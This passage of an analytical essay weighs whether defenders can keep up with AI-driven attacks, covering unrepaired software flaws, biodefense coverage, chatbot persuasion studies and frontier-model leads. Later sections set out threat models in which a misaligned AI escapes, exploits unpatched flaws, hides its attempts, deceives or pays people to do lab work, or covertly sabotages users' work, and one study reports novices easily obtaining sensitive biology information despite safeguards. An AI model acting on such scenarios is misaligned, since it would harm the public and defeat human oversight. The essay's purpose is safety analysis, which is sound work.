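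VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of all flaws, and that this share has stayed stable. Flaws found by AI do not seem to be unusually useful to attackers. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 percent.

But if the share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the company's researchers also found an increase. They counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. (Google's totals are far smaller than VulnCheck's share implies, so the two must count differently.) The researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that developers had already announced and fixed,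 not to a surge in zero-days.

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to the news site CyberScoop, the agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Good ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The autumn's attacks mostly succeeded because many organizations did not follow that practice, even though they could have.

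### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders an early advantage. On April 7, 2026, it started Project Glasswing, which gave open-source developers and selected companies, including Microsoft and Cisco, access to Mythos, a model it had not yet released, to search critical software for flaws. In October, Anthropic merged the project with its program for verified security professionals and created three levels of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

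Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the *maintainers*, the people who look after each project, often as volunteers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's published ledger of these findings had 7,349 entries on November 2, or 5,276 without duplicates and withdrawn reports. Of those 5,276, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and had not yet reported 193.

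Poireault was describing a harsh review by VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings between early September and early November but recorded only 15 more fixes. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes, and its figures leave out some repairs. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes lists 629 findings that maintainers have repaired, whether or not they answered the report. The repair rate therefore depends on the choice of figures:

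| Repairs | Compared with | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | All 37,966 findings | 0.6% |
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 5,083 in the ledger that Anthropic had reported | 4.3% |
| 629 repaired by maintainers | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 12.4% |

The first comparison is unfair because the 37,966 include every crash or suspected flaw the model produced, before anyone checked them. The last comparison is the most informative. In May, the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 repairs (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list). Since then, the share repaired has doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number waiting for repair has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

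These figures leave out flaws that partners find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If both counts are roughly right, they show how much easier it is for an organization to fix flaws in software that it controls and has engineers to maintain.

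Many reports also turn out to be wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but those were only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, checked 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had not yet decided on nine. Anthropic says human review limits the speed of the whole process. KIberblick reports that its own much smaller project checked all 120 of its findings before sending them out, and that developers have fixed 80 percent of them.

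Anthropic also says that different models increasingly find the same flaws. It doesn't give the rate of overlap, which would help show how close developers are to running out of flaws to find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. By the same method, if two models each find 100 flaws in a program and 10 are the same, the estimated total is about 1,000 (100 × 100 / 10). If 90 are the same, it is about 111. The true number is probably higher, because similar models tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

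### Why known flaws stay open

In the scaling model, a flaw is gone once the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to confirm the flaw, then write, test and release a repair. Then everyone who uses the program has to learn about the repair, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it. AI has sped up the first steps much more than the last ones. Murphy and Stone think that even in 2025, producing repairs was not the main delay. That year, Google said that developers had met its 90-day deadline for fixing 96.9 percent of the zero-days it reported to them.

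Attackers often start exploiting software flaws before organizations repair them. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that organizations take a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers are known to exploit (reported in Poireault 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The security firm Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (reported in Pogorelec 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

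Attackers also keep using old flaws. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws from a US government catalogue of exploited flaws and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. This is consistent with Rapid7's figure because Heaton includes many years of older flaws and measures to the date of confirmation, which may come long after the first attack. Organizations therefore have to fix urgent flaws within days without neglecting old ones.

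Old flaws pile up even in organizations that usually act quickly. Zorz (2026) reports in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* that, among 1,293 firms, between 86 and 97 percent of serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. Firms could have such high percentages even if they repaired most flaws quickly. Suppose a firm learns of 100 flaws a month, repairs 95 within days and never repairs the other five. After two years it has 120 open flaws, of which 105, or about 88 percent, are more than three months old. An attacker would still have 120 flaws to choose from.

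Murphy and Stone explain why so many organizations are slow to secure their systems. In a UK government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent required a second proof of identity at login. Even organizations that try to fix flaws can miss some. In March 2017 the credit-reporting agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used and repaired it within days, except on one old application that staff had overlooked. Attackers got in that May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to keep an accurate inventory of its systems and automate its updates, but it had not done so.

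Other organizations have to wait for their suppliers. After researchers announced the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, web companies repaired it quickly. But makers of industrial controllers and network equipment had to rebuild and test their products before customers could repair their systems, which took weeks. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, so their customers never got a repair.

Defenders often have good reason to be cautious. Ellis, who founded a company that pays outsiders to find security flaws, points out that a bad update can stop a company's payroll or a hospital's computers, so managers require tests and approvals. An attacker whose program fails can try again. Ellis concludes that defense won't catch up on its current course, because AI removes attackers' remaining limits while defenders' committees stay slow.

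Anthropic is responding by giving developers less time to fix flaws. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately and publish it after a deadline, which gives the developer a reason to act. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for months when other models can find it. It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in shared technical standards, which developers can't repair alone.

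The largest current repair of this kind is the move to *post-quantum cryptography* (codes that even a quantum computer couldn't break), which US agencies and technology companies urged in early December 2026. Many digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Someone who could forge signatures could pass off a harmful program as an official update, even on a computer that runs only verified code. Many decentralized defenses also rely on signatures, including passport-based proofs of citizenship, machines that obey only authorized commands, and Ethereum. Every device that checks a signature has to change, so organizations that patch late could delay the transition for years.

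### Wide access or a head start

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders gain more than attackers from wide access to powerful AI tools that find software flaws. He disagrees that slow repair might be a reason to keep these tools from attackers for as long as possible. He argues that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, so they can check it before release. He adds that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organization with older methods, so AI adds less to what they can do.

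Saxe also thinks that restrictions do little to stop attackers, who avoid closed models because companies can watch and block them there. Attackers instead use open-weight models, which are only a few months behind and have safeguards that can be removed. He wants companies to offer their best closed models widely, with monitoring for abuse, and to release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he fears, much of the democratic world's software will run on models that China indirectly controls.

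The argument for giving defenders a head start is the same as for Toner's adaptation buffer, and how much it helps depends on how fast they act. If Moody's median of 87 days holds, and every organization that has not installed a repair has the same chance of doing so each day, about 5 percent will have installed it after a week, 21 percent after a month and half after three months. If open-weight models lag by three months, as Naam estimated, about half of organizations would still be exposed when attackers caught up. In practice, fewer would be ready, because developers need part of the three months to write the repair.

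Saxe's argument also depends on speed, since he says what matters is who adopts the new abilities and how fast. His evidence that attackers had not transformed their methods dates from July, before the autumn rise in attacks. Yet the British agency's finding supports his main practical advice to use AI to fix ordinary weaknesses such as outdated software and accounts with too many permissions.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Saxe also wants closed models to give defenders an unfair advantage. They differ over who should count as a defender. Limiting access to a small group of partners leaves out most utilities and hospitals, but opening the best flaw-finding tools to everyone would not give curl's maintainer more time. Tools that help an organization track its systems and install fixes are better candidates for wide access, since they offer attackers little. Murphy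 and Stone think AI that kept an inventory of Equifax's systems would probably have found its forgotten application.

### Criminals and misaligned AI

Nearly all of this evidence is about criminals and spies. Criminals mostly want money, and they can stop looking once they have enough easy victims. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws, which helps a company decide what to repair first. But the 1.4 percent of flaws that attackers exploit are the ones they bother to use, and many of the rest may also work. A misaligned AI that needed to get into a particular laboratory or power company would have reason to try those as well.

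A head start over criminals also doesn't help if the attacker is the frontier model itself. If other models increasingly find the same flaws as Anthropic's, an escaped copy of Anthropic's own model could presumably find them again, even though Anthropic keeps the details of unrepaired flaws out of its ledger. The copy could then exploit any of the roughly 4,500 reported flaws still awaiting repair that are not false alarms.

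The attacker's dilemma is worse for a misaligned AI than for criminals. Ellis describes an attacker who makes a thousand attempts and is content if three succeed. An AI that had to stay hidden could be exposed by any one of the 997 failures if investigators traced it.

Formally verified software is more valuable against a misaligned AI than against criminals, because most defenses get weaker as the attacker gets smarter, while a correct proof holds even against a superintelligence, within the limits of its specification and hardware. Verified software can also limit the damage from a trusted AI that already has the passwords, by ensuring that no single account can do everything.

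Developers can get much of this protection without verifying all the world's software. They could start with the small programs that control access to data centers, power grids and laboratories, some of which may be no longer than seL4. But small infrastructure operators often have little money for security, so some of the places that most need verified software may be among the last to install it.

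## Evidence from biological attack and persuasion

Once developers have written a software patch, they can send it to millions of computers in a day, though many owners are slow to install it. Health workers have to give vaccines to people one at a time, while a pathogen spreads from person to person with no further effort from whoever released it. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, but British and American regulators did not authorize the first vaccines that had passed large trials until eleven months later, when the virus had already reached almost every country.

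### Why attackers have the advantage

Attackers have other advantages besides speed. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) points out that damaging a living thing is easier than repairing it, and that a medicine has to be safe while a weapon does not. An attacker can also choose one pathogen, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, identifies five asymmetries between attackers and defenders, of which four favor the attacker and one barely favors the defender.

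Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They cite one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. They also report that only 3 percent of 375 specialized biological AI tools had any safeguards. But they expect AI to help defenders detect pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs, and they think cleaner indoor air could probably reduce the danger whether or not an attacker used AI.

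Advocates of defensive acceleration can answer that most of the attacker's advantages hold against remedies designed for one pathogen after it appears, not against general protections such as clean air.

Human attackers also have a reason for restraint, because a contagious disease may spread back to them. A misaligned AI cannot catch a disease, so the only restraint on it would be its need for living people. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that separates lone attackers from states. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly cannot stop a state program, so other countries have to deter the state. An AI that needed people to do its laboratory work would resemble the lone attacker, while one that ran its own laboratories would resemble a state with no population to lose.

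### Eighteen times, or two

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. The number is about 15 for measles and was about 3 for the original Covid virus. An outbreak shrinks once precautions or immunity bring the average below 1.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin estimates how much three measures could reduce the spread of disease. Better air quality would cut transmission by a factor of 4. Immediate test results, which would let infected people know to stay home, would cut it by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune defenses of the airways would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. Each measles case would then infect about 0.8 people instead of 15, and the disease would die out. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined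 factor, and at the low end measles would still spread slowly among people with no immunity.

These are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. That may not be true, since someone who stays home because of a positive test spends more time where the air may not be filtered.

The estimate also assumes that the measures are in place wherever people infect one another. Let *c* be the share of transmission that the measures reach, and *k* the number of times they cut it there. The share of transmission that remains is

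(1 − *c*) + *c* / *k*.

Suppose the measures reach 60 percent of transmission because homes, buses and poorer districts go without. The remaining share is 0.4 + 0.6/18, or about 43 percent, so the measures cut transmission only 2.3 times. Better equipment would hardly help:

| Share of transmission reached | Cut with 18-fold measures | Cut with perfect measures |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
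| 80% | 4.1 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 9.7 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 15.4 times | 100 times |

If better air cuts transmission fourfold where it is used, as Buterin's figure assumes, then covering 95 percent of transmission with better air alone would cut the total by a factor of 3.5. All three measures together would cut it by less if they covered only 60 percent. The three together would have to cover about 71 percent of transmission to stop the original Covid virus and about 99 percent to stop measles.

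Partial coverage still slows an outbreak. If each infected person infects 3 others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If the measures cut that number to 1.3, one case leads to about 14. The slower spread would give vaccine makers extra months to work.

The formula is optimistic because it treats unprotected people as evenly spread. If they live in a few districts and mostly meet one another, the disease will spread there almost as fast as before. An attacker who knew where those districts were could also target them.

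### Trials, costs and installation

Ultraviolet lamps illustrate the importance of coverage. William Wells and colleagues installed them in some Philadelphia classrooms in the late 1930s. In a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 percent of the susceptible children in those classrooms caught the disease, compared with about 54 percent in classrooms without lamps. Later trials in rural New York and near London found little benefit. The usual explanation is that the children there also infected one another outside school, including on school buses.

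*Far-ultraviolet light* kills microbes but barely penetrates skin because of its short wavelength, so lamps could shine on occupied rooms. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, such lamps lowered the level of airborne bacteria by about 98 percent. Results from occupied buildings are weaker. In a trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of Australian care homes, published in 2025, infections were about 9 percent lower with the lamps, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial is weak evidence about the effect of lamps throughout a town, because residents were also exposed to the virus in places without lamps.

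Air filters are cheap compared with what they protect. A voluntary American engineering standard from 2023 recommends about 20 liters of clean air per second for each person in a classroom when infection is a risk, or 500 liters per second for a class of 25. If ordinary ventilation supplies a third of that, three portable cleaners could supply the rest for under $1,000, plus electricity and replacement filters. At that price, equipping the roughly two million classrooms in American public schools would cost less than $2 billion.

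Early in 2022, two years into the pandemic, 28 percent of American public schools told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that they used high-efficiency filters in classrooms. The federal relief money that paid for many of these filters ran out in 2024. If coverage were 28 percent everywhere, even measures that cut transmission 18-fold where they were used would cut it only 1.4-fold overall.

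Protective equipment has the same problem. In a Covid trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, researchers gave out masks and encouraged people to wear them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 11 percent in the villages that received surgical masks. A well-fitted respirator protects its wearer much better, but people must already have one when an attack begins. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks that a severe pandemic might require. Reusable rubber respirators cost perhaps $20 to $50 and last for months, so a government could afford to give one to every worker who runs a power station or water system.

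Most disease tests look for a genetic sequence that scientists already know. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, can reveal new pathogens too. The CDC already collects swabs from volunteers at airports and wastewater from aircraft, and in the winter of 2021–22 its program found one Covid variant weeks before anyone else reported it in the United States. But a variant of a known virus is easier to detect than an unknown virus that makes up a tiny fraction of a sewage sample.

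Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, an alarm that sounds when one person in 100,000 has the disease comes about 40 days earlier than one that sounds at one in 100. Early warning matters more when an infection spreads without symptoms, because hospitals would see no patients.

In 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* urged the United States to invest in AI-enabled disease surveillance, faster countermeasures and better screening of DNA orders. But the administration's budget proposal for that year would have cut $361 million, or about 36 percent, from the agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies.

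### What novices can do with AI

All these defenses matter less if attackers still find it hard to make a pathogen. Laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily learn from a text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether AI can replace it. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading AI models with the safety filters switched off.

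Four people in the AI group completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant, and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6 times, so AI may have given no help or more than doubled the chance of success. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

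The researchers gave participants a laboratory and materials and did not require them to combine the separate tasks into one project, so the results overstate how well novices would do in a real attempt. But it also did not test trained biologists, later models or automated laboratories. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

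The models' mistakes explain some of the failures. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 participants as having asked for the right materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded, so lack of manual skill may have been a smaller obstacle than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

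AI helps much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that experts also answered. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

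Automation could narrow the gap between planning an experiment and carrying it out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some equipment failures, and its demonstrations involved no living cells. Turner notes that the demonstrations are not evidence that novices can do dangerous work there. They do weaken the assumption that whoever requests an experiment must know how to perform it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on inexperience as a safeguard.

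A misaligned AI without its own laboratory might deceive or pay people like the novices in these studies. The 2025 trial suggests that most such helpers would have failed at the time. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that many barriers to making a biological weapon remained in August 2026. One interviewee agreed, but asked how likely it was that nobody would succeed within five years when so many people were working on the technology.

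### Mirror life

Mirror life is a harder case for passive defenses. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought the technology was at least a decade away and urged researchers not to develop it.

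Immune systems identify invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to mirror bacteria. The viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. With few natural enemies, they might persist in soil and water and infect plants and animals as well as people.

Clean air would still help indoors, because filters catch particles whatever their chemistry and ultraviolet light damages mirror DNA too. But people could also become infected from soil or food, or through a cut in the skin, and an 18-fold reduction in transmission between people would not prevent those infections. Buterin's other two measures would also work less well. Boosting the immune system would probably do less against something it can barely recognize, and common sequencing methods use natural enzymes that cannot read mirror DNA.

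For now, the best protection against mirror life is for nobody to build it. This is more practical than it would be for ordinary pathogens, since building a mirror organism would take years of specialized work in a few laboratories. AI could shorten that time, and an AI with its own laboratories would not be bound by the scientists' agreement not to build it.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

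Even cheap defenses protect people only if they want to install them, which is Buterin's third precondition. A persuasive AI could convince them that filters are a waste of money. Experiments since 2025 provide fairly good evidence of how well AI can persuade people in one conversation.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In the first, some participants watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, and others discussed the same issue with a chatbot. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant wrote 68. The chatbots changed more minds than the advertisements did. Every chatbot agreed to argue the side the researchers assigned.

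The table shows these results alongside others that Bengio and colleagues collected. The figures are changes in percentage points, but the studies measured those changes in different ways.

| What the AI tried to change | People | Shift with AI | Shift with human-made material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on college tuition for immigrants without legal status (Chen and colleagues) | Part of 12,988 | 20 | 14 |
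| Opinion on a higher minimum wage (Chen and colleagues) | Part of 12,988 | 14 | 6, estimated from an earlier study |
| Policy opinions, with one written message | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Policy opinions, in conversation | 76,977 | 12 | Not measured |
| Answers to trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 2,190 | 16.5 less belief | Not measured |

These effects are large for politics, where most advertisements barely change anyone's opinion. But Chen and colleagues paid people to take part and measured their opinions immediately after the conversation. Outside an experiment, a campaign has to get people's attention first, which often costs more than writing the message, and people also hear from the other side.

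This may be why the measured reach of AI influence campaigns has been small. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies that investigated such campaigns found little evidence that people shared the material widely. Only about 1 percent of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is AI-generated. There is limited evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than human manipulation.

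Larger models are more persuasive, but the increase has been gradual so far. One study found that training with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.8 points. If that continued, a thousandfold increase would add between 5 and 6 points. Developers can increase persuasiveness more by training a model on whether it convinced people. Tailoring arguments to the individual added about 3 points in some studies and nothing in others.

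Small reach is less reassuring when the persuader is an assistant people already use every day. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, so a misaligned one would easily get attention. It could also mislead users without arguing for anything. In one experiment, 108 people did realistic work with long documents, and those whose AI assistant was secretly trying to cause mistakes had an error rate 40 percentage points higher. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI becomes more persuasive with longer and more personal use, which cannot be seen in a single conversation.

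### An AI that checks what people hear

Buterin proposes defending against a superintelligent persuader with a loyal AI assistant on each person's own device. The assistant would be only slightly less capable than the persuader and would flag false claims and manipulative techniques as they arrived.

Yudkowsky challenged this hope in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, asking why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced delusions.

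The conspiracy experiment in the table answers part of his question. In 2024 researchers showed that a short conversation with an AI could weaken a false belief that people considered important, and the effect lasted at least two months. Severe delusions may be much harder to treat than conspiracy theories. Still, AI could already weaken some false beliefs before reports of AI-related delusions became common in 2025, and nobody had turned that ability into a service that reached the people who needed it. Yudkowsky's challenge is therefore strongest as a point about deployment, as with the schools without filters.

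A personal checker would itself also have to resist persuasion. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six open-weight models, the kind that people can run on their own devices, endorse real political messages that use persuasion techniques. Their endorsement varied with technique and topic. A checker with such tendencies might warn its owner about one kind of propaganda but approve of another.

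Simpler protections have done poorly. Bengio and colleagues report that labeling material as AI-generated has not made it less manipulative, and that people who know a lot about AI are just as easy to deceive as other people.

A warning about the persuader's motives seems to work better. In an experiment described in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT discussed economic policy with 2,144 Americans and used truthful arguments to move them toward the view of most economists. It persuaded people less if they had first read that it was politically biased against their side. A loyal checker could use this effect by warning people about a manipulative AI. But the warning in the experiment made people less open to honest arguments, so a manipulative AI could just as easily tell people that their checker was biased.

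## Whether the defenders' AIs keep up and can be trusted

Like Buterin's personal checker, any defense that runs on AI needs an AI that is both capable enough and on the defenders' side. Cotra argues that just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will need AI to find software flaws, catch high-speed fraud, filter propaganda and stop armed drones. Defenders facing human criminals mostly have to worry about whether their tools are good enough, but those facing a misaligned AI also have to worry that their own AI is misaligned, because developers train it in much the same way as the attacker.

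### What a lead is worth

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that, going by all the political theory that predates superintelligence, separate AIs for every country, company and person would clearly be better than one central system. He worried that such a world might not last, because one AI could so easily get ahead. If all the AIs grow exponentially, he said, the ratios between them stay the same. If they grow faster than exponentially, an AI that is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. In the worst case, growth comes in a single leap. Someone discovers nanotechnology, a much better algorithm or a way to get a hundred times more computing power, uses it to find the other improvements before anyone else, and takes over.

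An example with invented numbers shows how different the first two cases are. Suppose capability doubles every four months. A company six months ahead is one and a half doublings ahead, so its AI is about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as capable as its pursuer's. Now suppose the leader's AIs take over most of its research and its progress becomes ten times faster, with a doubling every 12 days. The pursuer, still at the old pace, takes six months to reach the level the leader had when it sped up. By then the leader has doubled its capability 15 more times, making its AI about 33,000 times as capable as the pursuer's. If the pursuer then speeds up just as much, the ratio stays at about 33,000.

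| Lead | Ratio at the normal pace | Ratio after the tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.3 | 16 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 180 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 33,000 |

Cotra also argues that when AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months produces a much larger gap in capability than it otherwise would. She fears that all other AI systems could then be useless against the leading company's. If that company were Anthropic, "we might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude."

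The ratios roughly compare how much research each side's AIs can do. An attacker that can do 33,000 times as much does not get weapons 33,000 times as good, but a much smaller advantage may be enough. In the earlier example of a system with 100 flaws, an attacker who finds every flaw succeeds almost two times in three against a defender who has a 99 percent chance of finding each one. The pursuer would do better than the table suggests if it could buy, copy or steal the leader's methods, and worse if the leader interfered.

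### The gaps in late 2026

Leads among publicly available models have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on an index of general capability for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. Using the same data, the news site The Decoder counts 17 changes in first place since February 2024 and finds that a typical model held it for about seven weeks. In late November 2026, Parekh gave Anthropic and OpenAI identical model scores.

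Open-weight models are a few months behind these leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a public proprietary model first scored as high. On December 3, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the gap had grown by a day every day since. Defenders therefore face a longer lag, on average, than the one on release day. Epoch AI's averages are somewhat larger, at four months for open-weight models since January 2026 and seven months for Chinese models behind American ones since 2023, with the Chinese lag ranging from four to 14 months.

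All these figures compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Parekh writes that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their unreleased models can do. A takeover attempt from inside a laboratory would start with these unreleased models, so defenders outside might be further behind than any index shows.

The tenfold speedup seemed distant in the spring of 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees surveyed that April estimated, on average, that AI made them about four times as productive, and that Kokotajlo's own estimate for programming was a factor of two. Overall progress speeds up less than staff do, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a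 guess that staff would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. Anthropic's own estimate implied a figure closer to 40 times.

By November, in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's AI development, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. They add that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as soon as summer 2027. This makes a strategy that relies on stable ratios between AIs look riskier than it did when Buterin gave his interview.

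### Two rules for the leader

Governments could try to keep several companies level. Cotra thinks this would be hard to do precisely and would work against safety, because companies in a close race have less time for alignment. She is more interested in two rules. The first would require companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model differently. An outside body would have to check compliance with both rules.

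These rules would do more against a power-hungry company than against a misaligned AI. The first rule would let outsiders use the strongest model and look for its faults, but the defenders would then depend on copies of the system they were worried about. The second rule works only if developers can reliably make a model obey the law, and doing that would already require solving much of the alignment problem.

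### Is six months too long?

Kokotajlo accepted that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular plan of attack if it prepared in time. But he worried that an AI with a six-month lead might find a plan its rival had missed, or sabotage the countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was rapidly improving itself, and at least one of them had an aligned AI. He thought that unlikely, because he expected the extra work of making an AI safe to set a company back by more than three months.

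Tom Davidson, commenting on the post, thought a six-month delay seemed fine because a takeover needs physical things such as factories, robots and weapons, which take years to build on a large scale, even for a superintelligence. He concluded that a world where only one lab solves alignment is safer than people assume, even if that lab isn't in the lead, and he saw this as a reason against merging everyone into one project.

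A model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in their draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, helps to locate the disagreement. The first powerful AI needs a time *A* to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals. The second appears after a lag *L* and needs a time *D* to prepare its defense. The second AI survives if

*L* + *D* < *A*.

In Davidson's example, an attack takes 36 months to prepare and a defense takes 24, so defenders can tolerate getting their AI six months after the attacker because the defense is still ready after 30 months. If an attack takes three months, it comes before the defenders' AI exists, so they lose however quickly that AI works.

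Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean toward the second case. They think it fairly likely that the lag will be longer than the attack and that defenses will take longer to prepare than attacks, at least while neither side has spent much. In one illustration, they assume that the lag lasts months and that attack and defense take days. The model then gives at least a 92 percent chance that a single AI ends up dominant.

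Davidson's argument is strongest for an AI that needs its own industry before it can strike, and weakest for one that could win by hacking or with a single pathogen. The model also leaves out that defenders can start work before they have a friendly AI. Installing air filters, manual controls and verified software beforehand shortens *D*. If three-quarters of the 24 months' work were already done, the defense would be ready 12 months, rather than 30, after the first AI started preparing its attack.

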